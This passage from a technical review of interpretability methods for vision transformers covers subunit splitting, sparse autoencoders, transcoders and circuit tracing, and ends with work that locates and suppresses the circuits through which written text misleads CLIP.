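A further experiment tested whether the subunits affect the output of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. To remove a cake from a description, for example, the researchers asked the model whether the picture contained a cake, found the subunits that pushed the answer towards "yes", and set them to zero. At the best setting, 69 per cent of the new descriptions omitted the chosen object, and 56 per cent of the other objects remained. Changing the original neurons instead gave, at best, 55 and 41 per cent. Changing subunits was therefore more precise, but it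 still removed nearly half of the objects that should have stayed.

### Why the exact split stops at attention

DUNE can compute exact contributions only when the weights are fixed, as they are in convolutions and the linear steps of an MLP. Attention weights change with the image, so there is no fixed list of weights to divide between a lipstick subunit and a boar subunit. *DUNE* covers linear layers and convolutions with 1 × 1 filters, and leaves attention heads to future work. One could try to split a head's value and output matrices, which are fixed, but this wouldn't separate the reasons the head attends to one token rather than another.

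A subunit in a ViT therefore shows which MLP neurons drove it, all of them on the same token. It doesn't show whether an earlier attention head brought the relevant information from elsewhere in the image. Later heads also still receive the same mixed value, because the network adds the subunits together before any other component uses them.

### Sparse autoencoders

DUNE also starts from single units, although in superposition the concepts lie along directions that spread over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for these directions. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Kim and colleagues use a common version, the TopK SAE:

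$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The input $x$ is one token's vector, with $d$ entries. The SAE turns it into a longer list $z$ with $f$ entries, the activations of its features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to the input:

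$$L = \sum_x \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$$

The SAE is trained without concept labels. It learns to separate concepts because it has to describe each token with few features. In the SAEs that Colin and colleagues trained on ViT-B models, the activations have $d = 768$ dimensions and the dictionary has $f = 7{,}680$ features. At most $k = 38$ features are active for each token, which is about half a per cent of the dictionary.

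Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status. If one rotates all the activations, rotating the SAE's matrices and constant the same way gives exactly the same features. The choice of coordinates makes single entries of the stream hard to interpret, but it does not affect what an SAE can represent.

The pentagon from the toy model shows how an SAE separates features and how it can fail. In the pentagon, five features share two neurons, and neuron 2 responds to both feature 2 (lipsticks) and feature 3 (boars). Suppose an SAE with $k=1$ has learned the five directions, and its encoder takes the dot product of the input with each one. A boar alone gives the neurons the values (−0.81, 0.59). The five dot products are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so TopK keeps only the largest, and the SAE's output shows feature 3 active and feature 2 inactive.

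Now suppose features 1 and 3 appear together. The neurons have the values (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The SAE encodes this as a lipstick at strength 0.62 and reconstructs the activations perfectly, although there is no lipstick in the picture. Nothing in the training loss favors the true pair. A small reconstruction error therefore shows that the dictionary can describe the activations, but not that it has the right features.

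### Blind ratings of neurons and features

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three ViTs. To test whether the features were easier to interpret than raw neurons, they drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from both. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 non-experts. They marked each visualisation as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron, and briefly explained their choice. Both groups rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer.

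This is good evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than the units they were compared with. Those units appear to have been coordinates of the residual stream, the SAEs' input. Such coordinates are likely to look mixed whatever the network represents, so almost any sensible choice of directions might have been easier to interpret. The study doesn't show whether SAE features are also easier to interpret than the 3,072 neurons inside an MLP.

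Kim and colleagues then annotated about 6,600 features by hand, 200 in each layer they covered, and checked one another's descriptions. Earlier layers had features for colours and lines, while later layers had features for parts and objects. One feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals. In the second layer, they found curve detectors that each prefer a particular angle and together cover all angles, much like those known from CNNs. Some of the hard-to-name features in the middle layers responded to the narrow gap between two objects or to vanishing points.

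How a feature is displayed affects whether people can name it. Many early features look meaningless when people see only whole photographs, but Kim and colleagues found them consistent once they also showed the patch with the strongest response. Some neurons in earlier studies might have seemed less mixed if those studies had also shown this patch.

### The part an SAE leaves out

A TopK SAE rarely reproduces its input exactly, and no feature represents the part it misses. *DUNE* compared several kinds of SAE on the output of DINOv2's last MLP. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each to account for what the previous ones left out. JumpReLU gives each feature its own firing threshold. The archetypal SAE restricts which directions the dictionary may contain.

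| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Variation reproduced | Accuracy | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% | – |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6% | 82.2% | 81.2% |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% | 78.1% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% | 13.4% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% | 91.7% |

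Replacing the activations with a TopK SAE's reconstruction lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about two points. In the ViT trained on labels, an SAE of the same kind missed a similar share of the variation, 13 per cent, but accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. The missing variation evidently matters more in some networks than in others. In either case, an auditor who finds no feature for lipstick can't rule out that the network uses it, because the information might be in the part that the SAE failed to reproduce.

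The JumpReLU SAE had the opposite problem. It reproduced almost everything, but its units scored lower than the original ones on both measures. An SAE that isn't forced to be sparse enough can meet its training target without separating any concepts.

DUNE's developers trained all these SAEs themselves, mostly with a target of 20 active features per token and on only two tokens from each picture. Other settings might narrow the gap. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) had already argued for SAEs in vision. Its measure is similar to DUNE's C-Score, but it uses a separate image encoder to compare pictures and isn't restricted to the top 100, so the two sets of scores aren't interchangeable.

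### Different runs, different dictionaries

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point may learn different features. The last column of the table shows the average cosine similarity between directions from two runs, after pairing them to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A plain SAE that encourages sparsity with a penalty instead of TopK scored only 13.3 per cent. If a feature appears in one run but not in the next, it is hard to argue that the network itself uses it.

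Archetypal sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of activations that the network produces, with positive weights that add up to 1. This stops the SAE from learning directions far from the data. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, with at most eight active per token on average. They summarised the network's activations on ImageNet as 128,000 cluster centres and formed every direction from those.

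In the comparison by DUNE's developers, the restriction raised the similarity between runs by less than six points over a TopK SAE and lowered the share of variation reproduced by almost four points. DUNE's own score of 91.7 per cent came from an easier test, because DUNE has no random starting point and its three runs used identical data. The runs differed only through numerical noise in the clustering software.

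Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the features are meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, gives the same answer every time, but in DINOv2 its components had a C-Score of 33.0, lower than that of the original units.

### Features that people still find hard to read

After showing that forced-choice scores have different baselines in different networks, Colin and colleagues compared SAE features, rather than single neurons, from six ViTs. They took one picture from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each model's answer. Participants saw nine of the pictures that a feature responded to most strongly, with heat maps of where it responded, and a generated picture. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. Clicks were given a *localizability*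 score, where 50 is chance and 100 is a click on the point of strongest response.

In a separate task, participants described the feature in their own words. *Agreement* measures how similar participants' descriptions were, and *confidence* is each participant's own rating out of 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Localizability | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
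| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are *foundation models*, trained on broad data for many uses, and all are the same size as ViT-B. Each scored lower than ViT-B on localizability and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located those features least accurately and agreed least about what the features were. A person's confidence in a label is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the feature.

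The models' performance on other tasks didn't predict how interpretable their features were. Features that responded in small, compact regions were easier to understand, and DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2. But six models are too few to show what causes the difference. All the SAEs had the same number of active features per token, and those for the five larger models had dictionaries of the same size. If a foundation model represents more concepts than its SAE could separate, some of the SAE's features would still mix concepts, and part of the difference in interpretability would come from the SAE rather than the network.

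An SAE feature can also have a clear role that is not apparent from its most active patches. Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 for many ImageNet classes. Such a feature responds all over the picture except on the object, so its most active patches show only background. Removing the object stops the response. The feature seems to mean something like "the object is in this picture, but not here". As with neurons that respond to high-norm tokens, labeling it from its most active patches would give the wrong label. Finding the right one requires changing the picture as well as looking at where the feature responds.

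### Directions or landmarks

All the SAEs described here assume that a concept is a direction and that further along the direction means more of the concept. They work best if these directions are nearly at right angles and only a few are active at once. Fel and colleagues found that their 32,000 features did not fully match this description. The directions overlapped more than random ones would, and they used some dimensions of the space much more than others. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and seemed to be the two ends of one scale. Three position features were weakly active almost everywhere.

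Part of this may come from the SAE, because an archetypal dictionary consists of averages of real activations. If the activations favour certain dimensions, the learned directions probably will too. Fel and colleagues also looked at the tokens without the SAE. Within an image, the tokens formed smooth, low-dimensional patterns that followed the objects, and removing position information left these patterns largely unchanged.

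They propose instead that concepts are regions around landmarks. In this account, which they call the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, landmarks come in groups, such as animals, positions and depths. A token combines a few groups, and within each group it is a weighted average of the landmarks:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $S$ is the set of active groups and $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ in group $i$. A token for a rabbit's ear might be mostly "rabbit" in the animal group, mostly "left" in the position group and mostly "foreground" in the depth group. The weights within a group add up to 1, so a token can't become more of a rabbit without becoming less of at least one other animal. The SAE formula also adds up weighted vectors, but its weights have no upper limit. The name comes from the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all points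 you can get by adding together one point from each of several sets.

Attention gives a reason to expect such a structure. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies within the region those vectors enclose. The layer adds its heads' outputs, so the result lies in the Minkowski sum of those regions. However, this proof covers only one attention layer and one image. The value vectors change from image to image, but the hypothesis needs fixed landmarks. The proof also leaves out what the MLPs and earlier layers add to a token's vector.

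If concepts are regions of activation space, pushing an activation along a lipstick direction should strengthen the effect only until the activation reaches the lipstick landmark. Beyond that point, the activation would be unlike those the network normally produces. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why the effects of changing SAE features often level off or reverse when the change is too large.

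Separating concepts would also be harder than SAE training assumes. The range 0 to 3 is the Minkowski sum of the ranges 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, but also of two copies of the range 0 to 1.5, so you can't tell from the sum alone which pair produced it. Similarly, a layer's final activations wouldn't determine the groups of landmarks. Recovering the groups would require the attention weights and the outputs of individual heads, which an SAE trained on the residual stream doesn't receive.

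The direct evidence so far is preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens tend to leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it. If real tokens completely filled a sum of regions, a straight line between any two of them would stay inside, so the hypothesis has to assume that they occupy only part of that space. Fel and colleagues also found that about ten landmarks per picture reconstruct its tokens at least as well as the SAE does, but the landmarks can be chosen separately for each picture, while the SAE must use one dictionary for all of them. A stronger test would fix the landmarks on one set of pictures, move the tokens of new pictures towards them, and check whether the effect on the network's output stops growing where the hypothesis predicts.

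## Can a ViT's computation be traced through the separated features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one point in a ViT, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. For example, SAEs might show that a lipstick feature in one layer and a make-up feature in the next are both active on a photograph of a dressing table. This doesn't show that the lipstick feature activated the make-up feature, which might have responded to a mirror instead. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that this limits the use of SAEs for finding *circuits*, which are small sets of connected units or features that account for something the network does.

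### Connecting features across layers

Kim and colleagues connect SAE features in what they call a *residual replacement model*. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer and make every feature a node in a graph. Each layer also has a node for its *error term*, the part of the activations that the SAE does not reproduce. Edges connect nodes in neighbouring layers.

For a given picture, they estimate how much each edge contributes to the network's answer. If $u$ is the activation of an upstream feature and $d$ the activation of a downstream one, the importance of the edge between them is

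$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $m$ is the score for the target class minus the average score over all classes, and $u'$ is the upstream feature's median activation across the dataset. Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 on a picture of an apple and a median of 0.5. Raising it by 1 would raise an "apple" feature by 0.4, and raising the apple feature by 1 would raise $m$ by 2. The edge then has an importance of 2 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 2. In other words, returning "green" to its median should lower $m$ by about 2 by way of the apple feature. This is a straight-line estimate, so it may be poor when the change is large.

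To find a circuit, Kim and colleagues start in the last layer and keep the $k$ nodes that matter most to the class. In the layer before, they score each node by the total importance of its edges to the nodes already kept, and again keep the top $k$. They repeat this back to the first layer. Earlier methods for language models ranked a node by its influence on everything downstream, so they could select a feature that had little to do with the rest of the circuit. Kim and colleagues also correct the gradients with their extension of LibraGrad.

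### Why they average over tokens

A full graph would also record which tokens each feature was active on. With 38 active features per token, as in the SAEs that Colin and colleagues trained, an image with 197 tokens has about 7,500 active features in each layer. Any of these could influence any active feature in the next layer through any of 12 heads, so there are about 670 million possible connections between two layers. Kim and colleagues average each feature's activation over the tokens, so their graph has only one node per feature.

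This also saves a lot of computation. A *backward pass* finds the gradient of one number with respect to everything upstream, so finding the edges into each of a layer's $f$ features on each of a picture's $T$ tokens takes about $T\times f$ passes. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one can add up a downstream feature's activations over all the tokens, weighting each by its effect on $m$, and get the total importance of every edge into that feature from a single pass. This reduces the number of passes from $O(T\cdot f)$ to $O(f)$, or from about 1.5 million to 7,680 for a dictionary of 7,680 features and 197 tokens. Kim and colleagues report a speed-up of about 200 times, to a few seconds per picture.

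### Tests on 1,500 pictures

Kim and colleagues evaluated their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures with three measures. *Faithfulness* is the share of the class score that the circuit reproduces on its own:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $G$ is the full graph, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. Removing a node means setting it to its median. If the full graph scores 10, the circuit 8 and the empty circuit 2, faithfulness is $(8 - 2)/(10 - 2) = 6/8$, or 75 per cent.

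*Completeness* is the same formula applied to the graph without the circuit. If that graph scores 3, completeness is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. A low value is better because it means little of the score remains without the circuit. *Causality* tests the links inside the circuit. Kim and colleagues remove the circuit's nodes in one layer and measure the average percentage drop in the activations of its nodes in later layers.

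All three measures are averages over circuits of different sizes. The table shows faithfulness as a percentage, and every row except the random ones uses the same edge-based selection.

| Nodes | How they were chosen | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | At random | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons | Ordinary gradients | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Neurons | Corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
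| SAE features | At random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| SAE features | Ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| SAE features | Corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Circuits made of features reproduce much more of the class score than circuits made of neurons with the same number of nodes. The difference is largest in CLIP, where neuron circuits do little better than random ones even with corrected gradients.

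Part of the difference could come from the error terms. A feature circuit can include a layer's error term, a single node containing everything the SAE missed. Neuron circuits have no such node. Kim and colleagues chose SAEs that missed less than 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, but that could still be a lot of information for one node. The neurons also seem to be residual-stream coordinates, and circuits of MLP neurons might do better.

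The completeness results are less informative. Removing the best feature circuits eliminated over 99 per cent of the class score in all three networks, but removing random features also eliminated 78 to 90 per cent.

Causality was about 54 per cent in all three networks, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random feature circuits. This suggests that the links have some influence, but on average almost half of the later features' activation remained after the earlier nodes in the circuit were removed. A circuit can therefore reproduce the network's output well while leaving out much of what activates its features.

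### A Granny Smith, a curve and a freight car

One of the circuits explains how ViT-B/16 recognises a picture of a Granny Smith apple. The circuit has three features per layer, and most of those in layers 0 to 5 detect green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they have become more specific to round fruit. In layer 9, a feature that fires only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the final layer, where it largely determines the answer.

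Kim and colleagues also found that features joined by important edges often have similar directions. This suggests that many edges reflect the residual stream carrying a feature forward unchanged. The chain of green features in the early layers may be an example, since each layer has its own SAE that must learn green again. Edges where the meaning changes, such as those from green and round fruit to Granny Smith, are more informative.

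The same method can explain a hidden feature if $m$ is that feature's activation instead of a class score. In the circuit for a layer 3 detector of upward-arching curves, colour contrasts combine into lines, lines combine into simpler curves, and those curves join with other lines to form the detector. Researchers had already found the same steps from contrast to line to curve in InceptionV1, which has no attention. The circuit for another feature, which responds to the left side of an object, includes position detectors but also the error term from layer 2, so part of what activates it remains unexplained.

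Kim and colleagues tested a practical use on seven ImageNet classes in which other researchers had found misleading associations. Pictures of freight cars, for example, often include graffiti. In a circuit from one picture, a "freight car" feature in layer 10 drew on layer 9 features for graffiti, containers and wheels. The team switched off the graffiti feature and its counterparts in the other classes.

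They then measured how well the ViT could tell pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading feature, using AUC. For the freight-car class, AUC is the probability that a picture of a freight car gets a higher freight-car score than a picture of graffiti alone. Averaged over the classes, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training pictures in each class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

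This is good evidence that features in the circuits influence the network's answers. But the researchers knew in advance that each class had a misleading association, and a person had to recognise it in the circuit. So the test doesn't show how often an auditor would find a misleading association that nobody had reported.

### What the graph leaves out

An edge in the residual replacement model combines the effects of everything between two layers, including the shortcut, 12 attention heads and the MLP. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention and the MLPs only indirectly, through gradients, and doesn't explain what these components do. If a lipstick feature activates a make-up feature, the edge doesn't show whether a head brought the information from another patch or the MLP computed it from the same patch.

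Summing the effects over tokens can also hide them. For example, a lipstick feature that raises the make-up feature on one patch and lowers it by the same amount on another has a total effect of zero. Kim and colleagues justify the averaging on the grounds that many tokens carry similar features and that their interactions add little information. That may be reasonable when a single object, such as an apple, fills the picture, but it is less reasonable when the relation between two objects matters.

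Because LibraGrad treats attention weights as fixed, the graph would also have no edge for a mirror that drew attention away from the lipstick.

### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A *transcoder* makes the MLP's part of the computation easier to follow. It is a sparse network like an SAE, but instead of reproducing its own input, it takes an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output. Training minimises

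$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2$$

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector $v$, which the feature adds to the token in proportion to its activation. Leaving normalisation aside, an earlier feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s\,(e_t\cdot v_s)$ to a later feature $t$ on the same token. The number $e_t\cdot v_s$ depends only on the learned weights, so it is the same for every picture, like a weight in a CNN.

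*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to a text-to-image model, points out that this connection is fixed only along paths that pass through MLPs alone, and these stay within a single token. When a path passes through attention, which connects different tokens, the method holds the attention weights at their values for one prompt, so the resulting graph describes only that prompt.

Even the fixed connections can be misleading. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes an attempt to read connections from a language model's weights, in which context-dependent parts of the network interfered with the analysis. The remedy was to emphasize connections between features that are often active together, which made the result depend on data again.

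A transcoder can also predict an MLP's output accurately without computing it the way the MLP does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that the transcoder could rely on shortcuts or memorised cases. Its predictions are also only approximate, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* represents the remaining error as a separate node.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) studies a variant for ViTs that reconstructs a layer's activations from features in several source layers. Contributions to the class token came from a wide range of earlier layers, while those to patch tokens were more concentrated. These contributions show which layers the information came from, but not which attention heads moved it.

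### From fire to anger

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how ViTs recognise abstract concepts such as "angry". They suspected that the networks rely on *metonymy*, in which a related thing stands for the concept, as fire does for anger. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer in a CLIP model and in DINOv2, then traced circuits for thousands of icons. For each icon, they averaged activations over its patches and weighted each edge in the circuit by the upstream feature's activation times the gradient of the downstream feature.

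To measure how much each feature matters, they give the class score a credit of 1 and pass it backwards along positive edges, in proportion to their weights. They call a feature's total credit its *MassFlow*. If two features feed the class score with weights of 3 and 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. If the first feature has two inputs with equal weights, each receives 0.375. Negative edges carry no credit, so a feature that suppresses another doesn't appear in the circuit.

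In CLIP, features for colours and shapes received the most credit throughout, while the share for objects, abstract concepts and text grew with depth. CLIP processed icons that were mainly a written word differently, going from simple visual features to features for lettering. This was much less clear in DINOv2, which learns without captions.

Three people examined 300 of the strongest links between a concrete concept and an abstract one. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6 per cent of the links, compared with 22.9 per cent of mismatched pairs. They classed 45.6 per cent of the real links as metonymic. When Ding and colleagues added strong noise to the features that accounted for half the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell to about a seventh of its original value. Adding noise to random features had a far smaller effect.

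The circuits are incomplete, however. To nearly restore the original class score, the researchers had to add back 3 to 4 per cent of the most active features outside the circuit. A random circuit of the same size failed to do this even with all the outside features added back, so the traced features are necessary.

It is also unclear how well these transcoders separate concepts. Each has 49,152 features, and up to 1,024 can be active at once, which is more than the 768 dimensions of the MLP's output. They may therefore have the same problem as the JumpReLU SAE, which reproduced activations well without separating concepts.

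The labels can hide this problem. To name a feature, Ding and colleagues find the concepts that are usually present when it is active, then drop any that aren't in the picture being studied. They note that a feature for both red and circles will be labeled only "red" if the picture has no circle. Similarly, a feature for both lipstick and boars would be labeled "lipstick" in a picture of a dressing table and "boar" in a picture of a forest. This makes each circuit easier to read, but a single label in one picture isn't evidence that the feature is monosemantic.

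### Heads as part of the circuit

Another approach includes the attention heads but not the separated features. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) treat each head and each MLP as a node. An edge is the vector that one component adds to the residual stream and a later one reads. To limit the number of edges, they treat the inputs to all the heads in a layer as one node. Counted this way, a ViT with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer has about 2,000 edges.

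They test the edges one at a time on pairs of pictures, one showing an object and the other the same picture with the object removed and the gap filled in. They replace each edge's vector with the one from the picture without the object. If the score for the correct class hardly changes, they remove the edge from the circuit.

In a ViT-B trained on labels, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges kept classification nearly perfect for their own class. The best of the faster, gradient-based methods needed about ten times as many edges. However, the remaining edges still carried information from a version of the picture without the object, including its background. The circuit can therefore restore the missing object in an otherwise working network, but it can't recognise the object by itself.

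The slower method has to test every edge at least once, and it doesn't find the same circuit each time. Circuits for the same class from different samples of pictures had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, defined as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 200-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.6 would share 150 edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the network, where several routes can perform the same function. The search method could also cause it, because whether an edge seems necessary depends on which edges have already been removed.

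An edge shows which components are connected, but not what information passes between them. The vector passed along an edge can have 768 numbers and contain information about both lipsticks and boars. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses smaller nodes, including individual MLP neurons and each head's query, key and value, for 74,160 in total. This can separate the information a head carries from how its attention is determined, but the neurons may still be polysemantic. Two identical runs of this method differed on about 3 per cent of the nodes (some 2,200) because of small numerical differences on the hardware.

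### Features inside each head

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) separates features while keeping track of which attention head each one comes from. Earlier SAEs for attention outputs, such as those for GPT-2, combined all the heads in a layer before extracting features. This method instead gives each head its own encoder. A shared decoder then combines the features to predict what the whole attention layer adds to the residual stream.

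The drawback is that one feature can't represent an operation that several heads share, as in attention superposition.

Because each feature belongs to one head, its activation can be traced to particular tokens. Let $A_s$ be the head's attention weight on token $s$, and $g_s$ the amount that the token's value vector contributes to the feature before weighting. The effect of slightly raising the token's attention score is

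$$A_s\Big(g_s - \sum_r A_r g_r\Big)$$

In the three-token example, the formula gives 1.00 for the lipstick and −0.88 for the mirror. The negative value shows that the mirror draws attention away. However, Liu and colleagues discard negative values when they compute their scores, because they are looking for tokens that support a feature.

CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the picture. To find the heads that read text, they added text to pictures at known locations and measured how much each head's features depended on those patches. Features in text-reading heads had low clarity scores, as measured by SemanticLens, because the pictures that activated them often had only the lettering in common. Low clarity is weak evidence that a feature is polysemantic, since a feature for similar-looking words can have one meaning and still activate on very different scenes.

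To test their choice of heads, Liu and colleagues made the class token ignore the image patches in those heads. On one set of pictures with misleading text, average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 45.6 to 75.8 per cent when they chose the heads by text attribution, and to 82.4 per cent when they chose them by clarity. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.4 and 1.0 points respectively, although one model lost 2.9 points. This is strong evidence that the heads carry text into the class token. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the test blocked everything the class token receives from the patches through those heads.

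Liu and colleagues analysed only the last 20 per cent of each network's layers, where the heads' outputs are most distinct. Żukowska and colleagues used their edge method to find circuits for the same kind of attack, then suppressed them by subtracting the direction associated with the added text. For large text, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Intervening only in early layers also worked, so the text probably affects the network well before the heads that Liu and colleagues studied.
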